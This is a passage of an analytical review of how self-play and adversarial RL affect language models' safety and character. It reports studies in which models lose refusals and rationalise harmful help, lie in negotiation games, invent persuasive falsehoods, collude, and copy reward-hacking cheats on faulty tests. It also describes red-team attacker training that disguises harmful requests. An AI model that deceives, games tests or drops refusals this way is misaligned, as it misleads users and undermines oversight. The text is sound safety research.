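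The training data could also be the cause, even though it was harmless. Every example was a request followed by an attempt to meet it, and none of the requests called for a refusal. A model could learn from this that it should always try to do what it is asked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that tasks a model generates for itself may leave out rare but important safety cases, and Absolute Zero's tasks include none of these cases.

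Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One would keep the data fixed and vary how long or how hard the model trained on it, to see whether safety falls as training increases. The other would keep the training the same but add a few requests that the model ought to refuse. If the model then kept refusing such requests, the main problem would be that the original data lacked them.

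Imitation may have done more damage because it pulls the model further from its starting point. RL reinforces answers the model already tends to give, while the fine-tuned copy had to reproduce a fixed set of solutions, many of them written by much-changed later versions of the model. This is a guess, since the comparison didn't control for how much each method changed the weights. If it's right, self-play can teach a model these puzzles with relatively little damage.

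Shao and colleagues also tried to repair a different model, the 7B base version. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, with 1,000 safety examples. The model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64 per cent before self-play. They call this insufficient, but it recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers lost, and the remaining gap of five out of 400 could be chance. The model was still unsafe after the repair, as it had been before self-play.

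### The same loss without self-play

Models trained on mathematics or code without any self-play also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the drop is often much larger. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, RL or both. The original models almost never gave harmful answers to the test requests, but the reasoning versions usually did.

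The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right at least 95 per cent of the time. In their reasoning, they often noted that a request was harmful and then justified helping anyway, for instance by assuming the user had an innocent purpose. Internal measurements of one model showed that training had made it more inclined to comply.

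Yong and Bach also ran an experiment close to the second one suggested above. They added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training data, and the model then refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The original training data contained none of the excuses that models later made for helping. These results favour the idea that ordinary reasoning data does harm by leaving out refusals. However, Yong and Bach fine-tuned on existing examples, and self-play might need more safety examples because it keeps generating new tasks.

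The loss therefore doesn't require self-play, and we can't tell whether self-play adds to it. Testing this would require training two copies of one model with the same RL method for the same number of steps, one on puzzles it wrote itself and the other on puzzles written by people. Neither study did this. If both copies lost refusals at the same rate, self-play would matter only as another way of training a model on code. The losses in *Self-Jailbreaking* look far larger than those in the Absolute Zero models, but the starting models were much safer and the tests were different, so this difference doesn't show that self-play weakens refusals less.

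In a forum discussion of the Absolute Zero paper by Zhao and colleagues, one commenter argued that the main danger is learning from reward instead of human data, rather than letting a model set its own tasks. The results so far support only part of this argument. Models can start refusing less often without setting their own tasks, but this can also happen when they imitate fixed examples, with no reward.

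### How far self-play moves a model

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) measured how much Absolute Zero changes a model's weights. In the 7B coding model, training left about 45.7 per cent of the weights exactly the same. Ordinary RL on a fixed set of problems left more of them unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left fewer. The comparison models were public models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, so differences in the length and content of training may explain part of the gap.

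This ordering fits the ablation, in which imitation reduced the model's safe answers more than self-play did. It also suggests that ordinary RL would reduce them even less, which the missing comparison with human-written puzzles could test. But the measure counts a tiny change to a weight the same as a large one, and a small change to the right weights may be enough to stop a model refusing. Chae and colleagues leave open whether self-play makes models forget more or less than other methods.

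Chae and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell sharply during self-play, so the model's outputs became more predictable. It fell more slowly in a 3B model when they stopped updating the proposer. If training narrows behaviour in general, a model that used to comply with a certain request 60 per cent of the time might end up complying nearly always, even though nothing in training concerned that request. They measured entropy on the training tasks, however, so we don't know whether the narrowing extends to ordinary conversation.

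Chae and colleagues also tested whether self-play teaches a model to do anything it couldn't do before. They gave the trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With only a few attempts, the trained model did better. With many, the untrained model caught up and even seemed slightly ahead, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mostly makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach.

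If the same is true of conduct, self-play would change how often a model does things it already does occasionally, rather than give it a new character. The drop in refusals fits this well, since the starting models already complied with about a third of the harmful requests. It's also what we would expect if RL selects among characters learned in pretraining. But the evidence comes from coding and mathematics problems, in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for conduct, or for longer runs in richer environments.

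### The "uh-oh moment"

The most quoted evidence that self-play changes a model's personality is a single piece of reasoning from Zhao and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B. At step 132 of training, the model generated a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and said that such training still needs oversight.

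The statement sounds less sinister alongside the model's instructions. The proposer's prompt is to write a program that takes deep reasoning to work out. It describes the puzzle as an I.Q. test that a "test subject" will have to solve, and lists difficulty as one of the standards for judging the result. A puzzle meant to outsmart its readers is more or less what these instructions call for, but the model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself.

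Models often pick up strange language from their pretraining text. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a trillion-parameter base model that swore when it found a mistake, proposed to "wing it" and called itself a genius. The paper attributes these phrases to internet forums and people's raw working notes. A boast about outsmarting humans could come from the same sources, or from science fiction.

Zhao and colleagues report several worrying traces, but we can't tell whether self-play caused them without knowing how often they occurred before and after training. Researchers could give the same proposer prompt to every checkpoint a thousand times and count the hostile remarks. Even an increase might reflect only a change of style, unless the model also wrote more obscure programs for users who wanted clear ones. Shao and colleagues didn't test the Llama model for safety, so we don't know whether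 its behaviour changed along with its language.

Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with the solver's programs for doing the same job. The proposer's were slightly more complicated on average, even though the same weights played both roles. But the proposer also seems to have helped the solver. Its programs often included comments explaining what the code did, and performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed them. They suspect the comments had been giving the solver useful hints.

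A commenter in the same forum discussion described a more plausible way for the proposer to damage the solver's character. The proposer might find puzzles that the solver can always answer but often refuses, perhaps because they resemble hacking. If the solver refuses six times out of eight, its success rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75, the same as for a puzzle that is actually difficult. Because the solver loses points when it refuses and earns a reward when it answers, training would teach it to do things it would otherwise refuse, and emergent misalignment might follow. Shao and colleagues found only harmless coding tasks in the data they examined, so this probably didn't cause the losses they measured. A proposer that could write puzzles in any subject would have far more opportunity to find ones the solver tends to refuse.

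### Losing refusals and changing goals

A model that refuses less has become less cautious about harmful requests, which is a change in disposition, but it hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal. In nearly all of these tests, a user asks for something harmful and the researchers check whether the model provides it. A model might comply because it wants to do harm or because it simply does what people tell it.

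In another experiment, Shao and colleagues lowered a model's refusal rate without changing its weights. They gave a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model written notes from its earlier programming work, and its refusal rate on the malware requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. When they told the model to treat the notes only as a reference, the rate rose to 66.9 per cent. The notes more likely made the model concentrate on finishing the job than gave it a desire to write malware, since one added sentence would be unlikely to remove part of such a desire.

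Some developers train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request, so that researchers can measure dangerous abilities that a normal model would refuse to show. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that this training can cause wider problems, but doesn't have to. Adding questions about the model's character to the training reduced the problems, and so did training on specially written documents. A model can therefore stop refusing and keep most of its character, although it may need extra training like this to do so.

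SEAgent's trouble with phishing websites comes closest to a change that goes beyond obedience, because the danger came from the environment rather than the user's request. The trained agent clicked on phishing links that the original would have avoided. Shao and colleagues suggest that repeated practice may make an agent so focused on finishing its task that it neglects safety. That would be a real change in disposition, towards recklessness with its user's interests, but there is no sign that the agent was pursuing some other outcome.

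Researchers looking for a changed goal would have to test for harm that nobody requested. They could ask for an ordinary program and check whether the model slips in a security flaw, or give it a chance to gain something by misleading a user who trusts it. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues ran tests like these on the Absolute Zero models or gave them a questionnaire about personality or values. Such tests would be fairly easy to run because the models from before and after training are public. Researchers would need to repeat each question many times, and they could check whether any difference came from self-play by comparing a third model trained on human-written puzzles.

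## Experiments that reward models for beating others

Training in a game or a market can reward a model for taking advantage of others, which makes a change in character more likely than when a model writes and solves Python puzzles, where it has nobody to exploit. But a model that exploits its opponents may only have learned how to win that game. To test whether its character has changed too, researchers would have to train a model against copies of itself and then see how it treats people when it isn't competing. Nobody seems to have run that whole experiment, although several studies cover part of it.

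### How cooperative models became greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the training is true self-play, and the update credits each side only with its own winnings. The researchers used three games, each lasting several rounds:

- The first is the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never names the game and calls the moves A and B, so the model can't simply recall what it has read about it.
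- In Split No-Comm, two players claim shares of hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know the values. If they claim more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims. Together they do best when each item goes to whoever values it more, but each gains by claiming everything.
- Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before claiming coins, so they can tell the truth or bluff.

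Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they at first earned more than mutual defectors would, then gradually fell to that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players would before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma started badly and became greedy without any such early success. Own-action credit led to defection in these runs, although in theory it need not when players meet repeatedly and can retaliate.

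The greedy models in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, and that model sometimes lied. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock. It would then argue that the coins were worth more to it, so GPT-OSS should ask for fewer, and GPT-OSS went along with this.

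The difference probably arises because a greedy copy claims everything whatever it is told, so lying to it brings no reward. GPT-OSS kept responding as if the lies were true, so training kept rewarding them. If that's right, a gullible fixed opponent could train a model to deceive more than self-play does, at least in games where the copies learn to ignore each other.

### Training that kept models cooperative

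The simplest remedy is joint credit, which rewards each side for the sum of both payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 49.9 points a round with each other, compared with 27.5 for the greedy models. But almost any opponent could exploit these cooperative models. When they played the greedy models, they got 17.5 points a round and the greedy models got 50.6.

The paper's main method, Advantage Alignment, makes cooperation depend on how the game has gone so far. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than average. Let *A* be the model's advantage from its current action, *B* its partner's advantage in the same round, and *S* a running total of the model's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most. Ordinary RL weights the action by *A*. Advantage Alignment weights it by

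*A* + β*BS*,

where β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β is 1 and an action costs the model 1 point but gives its partner 3. If the model has been doing well and *S* is 2, the action scores −1 + 6 = 5, so training encourages it. If the model has been doing badly and *S* is −2, the action scores −7. In the theory of moral preferences, κ was a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, whereas here the weight rises and falls with the model's recent fortunes.

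Qwen models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split and lost only narrowly to greedy models, 26.2 to 30.0. They took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. When the researchers trained a new model to beat one of these Qwen models, the new model learned to cooperate. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output.

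Without the extra term, every run became greedy, even when models trained against a pool of earlier versions, which helps with the circling that game theory predicts. With the term but no pool, models still became greedy in Split No-Comm.

Developers can also write a moral rule into the reward, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either against tit-for-tat, a fixed program that copies the other player's last move, or against a second language model learning at the same time. When the reward was only the game's payoff, the model learned to defect in both cases. Constant defection against tit-for-tat is a poor choice even for a selfish player, because it earns 1 point a round while constant cooperation earns 3. The model seems to have learned to take the immediate gain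 and ignore the retaliation.

Tennant and colleagues then tried two moral rewards. Their "deontological" reward did not depend on the payoffs and subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player that had just cooperated. The model soon stopped doing this almost entirely. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the rule didn't require that. Their "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. It also produced cooperation, though less reliably when two models were learning together.

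The moral rewards also partly undid selfish training. A model trained for 500 rounds on its own payoff and then 500 on a moral reward played later test games much like one trained on the moral reward throughout. Developers might therefore be able to correct a model that has become selfish, although this model was very small and its selfish training was short.

### Does the habit leave the game?

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The utilitarian model cooperated in all of them, even in one where the players would have earned more in total by defecting. This is another example of goal misgeneralisation. The model was rewarded for the total payoff, but in the prisoner's dilemma cooperating always maximises the total, so the model could learn to cooperate without learning to maximise the total.

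The model may have learned an even simpler rule, which is to pick the action with the lower number. In training, "action1" meant cooperate and "action2" meant defect. The new names were "action3" for cooperate and "action4" for defect, so a model following this rule would have appeared cooperative in every game. Tennant and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the original names. The models' behaviour changed, and the researchers concluded that the models had tied each name to its old meaning. A preference for low numbers doesn't explain the behaviour of the deontological model as easily, since that model mostly defected after the other player defected and almost never after the other player cooperated.

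A broader test comes from Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three tests of how it treats or regards other people:

- In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so greed can't be a defence against a greedy opponent.
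- Social Value Orientation tests ask for a choice among several ways of dividing money with someone else.
- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks how well statements about superiority and rivalry describe the person answering.

The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. This is the most direct evidence so far that training a model to beat someone can change its disposition, and it fits the persona account, since someone who keeps exploiting a cooperative partner probably is selfish. But two of the tests involve dividing money. A model that had learned to make its own number as large as possible would look selfish on both, and might still be considerate in a conversation without numbers. The questionnaire resembles the training game less, but it measures how the model describes itself, which may not match how it behaves. Yudelson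 and Ivanov's coding models learned to cheat on tests without becoming broadly misaligned, which is a reason not to assume that the change extends beyond what these tests measured.

The fixed opponent also makes it hard to apply the result to self-play. An opponent that always cooperates rewards exploitation throughout training, but a copy of the model soon starts defecting too. The model is then mostly defecting against a defector, which even decent people do, so the persona account predicts a smaller change from self-play. Researchers could check this by giving Jiao and colleagues' three tests to models that became greedy through self-play. The code for producing such models is public.

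### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Models can also compete for an audience's approval, as advertisers and politicians do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people, who each commented on both versions and chose a favourite. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

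This training changes the model's weights, but it is at most distantly related to self-play. Although both competing messages come from one model, a fixed audience picks the winner and never gets better at spotting exaggeration.

The table gives the results for text feedback on items the models hadn't trained on. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

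| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The trained models invented details that made a message more appealing or dramatic, even though El and Zou had explicitly instructed them to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

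The study's most quoted figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 false posts to about 49 across 1,024 news stories. That is a large change, but Llama's false posts became less common after the same training. The sales results are much weaker evidence, since Qwen went from roughly 9 misleading pitches to 13 and Llama from roughly 23 to 27, which could easily be chance.

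El and Zou's abstract also combines results from different models. It reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from a Llama model trained without text feedback, whose misleading pitches rose by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

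El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again on average, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The choice of judges evidently affects what a model learns to do for approval. The ability to persuade seems more general, since real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

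El and Zou call the effect emergent misalignment in their subtitle, but they looked for harm only in the kind of message each model had practised. A model that embellishes sales pitches may be honest about everything else. Some of the damage may also come from fine-tuning rather than from competing. Training a model on a random choice between its two messages would help test this.

### Games that reward trickery

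Researchers have mostly used self-play on language games to try to improve models' reasoning, and they have succeeded. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Adversarial Taboo, the secret-word game. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then played copies of themselves and learned from the winning side of each game.

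After three rounds of self-play, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge had risen from 49.2 to 52.6. A version trained only to imitate GPT-4's games and follow ordinary instructions reached 51.2, so self-play added about 1.4 points. Similar training on two guessing games with no adversary slightly lowered the average, which gives developers a reason to prefer games in which the model must fool an opponent.

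In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The model's average score across eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Liu and colleagues also found that the model used some of the same reasoning methods in the games and in mathematics. Late in training, it worked through a problem case by case in 72 per cent of the games they examined and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. A habit of bluffing learned in the games might also carry over to other tasks.

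The result that looks most worrying is the model's improvement at Truth and Deception, a game it hadn't practised, though most of this seems to come from getting better at following rules and thinking ahead. Its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no talking and no hidden information, reached 79.9 per cent, and Qwen's standard instruction-trained version, which had no self-play, reached 75.5. Practice at negotiating may have helped a little, since the negotiation-trained model won 55.8 per cent of its Truth and Deception games against models trained on the other two games.

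Winning a deception game shows that a model can deceive when the rules call for it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model will deceive a user. Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge, and Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and play in other games, but neither team's benchmarks measure honesty or personality. No one else seems to have tested whether practice at deception games makes a model less honest elsewhere.

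The tools for such a test exist. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception in conversation against human ratings, then uses RL to make models less deceptive. Researchers could use the same measures on a model before and after self-play on Taboo or poker. Cheng and colleagues' method might do less harm than most, because it mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the self-play and penalised large changes to the model, both of which would tend to preserve the model's usual manner.

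### Habits that spread without training

Copies of a model can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without any change to their weights. In Han, Xiong and colleagues' *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026), each agent sees a record of earlier choices and rewards in its prompt, so it can change its behaviour based on what worked.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game, all running the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each agent decides whether to collude. If enough of them do, the colluders gain, and otherwise they lose. Before the games, the researchers trained some versions of the model not to collude. The weights changed only during this training. When success required four colluders, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 35.7 per cent of those trained with the more effective of two methods. Over three rounds, collusion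 rose when two or four colluders were enough, even among the trained agents. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

The agents were apparently responding to evidence about what worked, since the same process that spread collusion in one game eliminated it in another. Earlier training sometimes held up. In a bargaining game, a model trained to stick to its assigned side kept doing so for six rounds, while the untrained version increasingly gave way. The drift can also happen without other agents. After a few easy mathematics problems, models used a coding tool less often on hard ones and got more of them wrong.

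*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating among agents with fixed weights. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so honest code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, only 7 per cent cheated. When teams shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of the agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that could see only honest work.

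Cheats spread even after being rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Some models were much more likely to copy cheats than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid also checked whether the habit lasted, and found that most of the change ended with the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where cheats spread without any label saying they had been accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second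 problem.

Training could make a copied cheat permanent. In self-play, a model often sees its own earlier work. The Absolute Zero proposer, for example, reads a few of its old puzzles before writing a new one. If one of those examples contained a trick that had got past the checker, the model might copy it, earn reward for the copy and become more likely to use the trick even when no example is shown. Vaid's agents never trained on what they saw, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

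## Training attackers against defenders, and debaters against each other

Developers also set models against each other to make them safer or more honest. One method trains attackers against defenders. Another is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge tries to work out which is true. Both methods need a player that behaves badly, and in self-play that player has the same weights as the model the developer is trying to improve.

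### One model as attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They call the method Self-RedTeam, after red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Each round starts with a request from an existing dataset. Half the requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and the other half are similar but harmless, such as one for a program that reads public government files. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the request, trying to disguise a harmful one so that the defender will comply, or to make a harmless one look suspicious so that the defender will refuse. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role it reasons privately before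 it writes, and the other role sees only the final text.

A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite score. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles also get a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the intent of the original request.

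### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores the defender −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score couldn't be higher than −1. But the defender could then gain by refusing every prompt, which would score at least 0, and this contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

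This argument depends on several assumptions:

- "Safe" means safe according to the judge. An answer that fools the judge counts as safe however much harm it does.
- The defender can always refuse, and the judge never scores a refusal below 0.
- The attacker can send any prompt, including the same one every time.
- Training reaches an exact equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that it will, and self-play can circle instead.
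- The game is exactly zero-sum. The rewards for format and for preserving intent are not, so Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which strategies each role may use.
- The defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The paper's proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but one of the limits on strategies forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. The paper doesn't mention this problem. We can repair the proof by also assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, which is plausible.

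The last assumption matters more, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a safe and helpful answer scores 1, a harmful answer scores −1, and the defender gives each half the time on some prompt. Its average score on that prompt is 0. If the attacker can already keep the defender's average score at 0 with another prompt, such as a harmful request that the defender can only refuse, it gains nothing by switching to this one. This can be an equilibrium even though the defender answers one prompt harmfully half the time. For a model that samples its answers, the proof guarantees only that the average score on each prompt won't be negative.

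### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The table shows percentages for five models before and after training. The first two results columns use disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training requests. The last column shows how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model, as measured by AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests | Conversation score |
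|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

All five models became much safer, and the Qwen models lost very little usefulness. The abstract's figure of "up to 95%" improvement matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. But the five models were still far from the secure defender in the theorem. When another system attacked the 7B Qwen model over several turns of conversation, it achieved 44 of 50 harmful goals before training and 40 afterwards.

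Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks. The 14B version gave harmful answers to 50.5 per cent of the disguised WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2 per cent for the self-play version. But on prompts telling the model to play a character without rules, the two were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. Training against a live attacker seems to have helped most on attacks similar to those in training. The attacker clearly benefited from a changing opponent. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent.

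Safety training alone lowered the 14B model's conversation score from 36.9 to 21.0. A version trained only as the defender fell to 22.5, so playing the attacker wasn't the main cause. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding 30,000 ordinary requests, paired with the original model's answers, to the training data, and the table shows models trained this way. Even so, the 3B model's score for following precise instructions fell from 63.4 to 54.9 per cent.

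### Giving the attacker its own weights

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object both to sharing weights between attacker and defender and to treating the game as zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker earns reward only when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

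AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models at the same time. Its judge picks the better of two answers, because Paulus and colleagues expect models to be more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring each one. They compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, using the released Qwen version of Self-RedTeam and training a Llama version themselves. All figures are percentages, and higher is better in the last two columns.

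| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Compliance with harmless requests | Arena-Hard conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
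| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models safer than Self-RedTeam did and improved their conversation scores. Paulus and colleagues report "slightly decreased compliance", which is a fair description for Qwen. But Llama failed to comply with about 30 per cent of the harmless requests that looked harmful, up from about 1 per cent before training. On a different test of harmless requests, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent, so the drop in compliance may be limited to requests written to look like attacks.

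These results don't show that Self-RedTeam did worse because it shared weights. A version of AdvGame with separate models but a scoring method closer to Self-RedTeam's gave harmful answers to 14.9 per cent of the HarmBench attacks and 22.3 per cent of the WildJailbreak ones. On HarmBench, most of AdvGame's advantage therefore came from other parts of the method. AdvGame's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent without the pairwise judge, to 49.5 per cent when Paulus and colleagues stopped generating the training text from a running average of recent weights, and to 16.6 per cent when they kept the attacker fixed.

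*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge, updating an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe answer that is also useful. Several other models vote on the labels used to train the evaluator, so it doesn't learn only from its own judgments.

After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 defender had fallen from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailbreakBench and from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on AIR-Bench. Its reasoning scores barely changed, going from 64.3 to 64.9 on graduate-level science questions and from 86.7 to 85.7 on following instructions. The largest drop in a reasoning score was in the 4-billion-parameter model, which fell from 67.4 to 65.2 on competition mathematics. These scores don't measure whether the defenders also refuse harmless requests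 more often.

### Does the attacker change the assistant?

Self-RedTeam rewards the same weights for disguising bad intentions and for detecting them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this too, with a method called Safety Self-Play in which the attacker's reward is always 1 minus the defender's. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the method has to reward each role separately. The network can tell which role it is playing only from the prompt, so a user's prompt that resembles the attacker's instructions might bring out the attacker's habits.

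Paulus and colleagues argue that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. This is true in the sense that anyone who can supply the attacker's instructions can get the model to write attacks. But they give no measurements to support the claim, and being able to write attacks doesn't mean the model treats ordinary users any worse.

The clearest evidence of leakage between roles is of safety training affecting the attacker, rather than attack training affecting the assistant. Liu and colleagues found that a model's safety training can leak into the attacker role. Paulus and colleagues had the same problem when Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, and they had to use a version with its refusals removed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes the first stage of training an attacker as learning to overcome such refusals. If the same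 weights were later used as an assistant, some of that loss of caution might carry over.

In Self-RedTeam, any such effect was too weak to make the defender less safe overall. The finished models refused harmful requests more often, even though they had also practised writing them. But a model could refuse more of these requests and still become more willing to manipulate a customer. The closest thing to an honesty test in Liu and colleagues' results is TruthfulQA, where the 3B model's score rose slightly, from 41.6 to 42.6 per cent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, so it provides very little evidence about whether the model would lie to get something. No published study seems to have measured whether training the same weights to attack and defend makes the everyday assistant more hostile or manipulative.

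I expect the effect to be fairly small in Self-RedTeam. The attacker's instructions describe it as "a helpful red teaming assistant used by developers", which gives the model an innocent reason for its attacks, much as inoculation prompting does. Much of the training also rewards good behaviour, and the 30,000 ordinary answers pull the model back towards its original character. In OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. Under the distortion account, though, a model rewarded for deception could loosen its idea of honesty whatever reason it was given.

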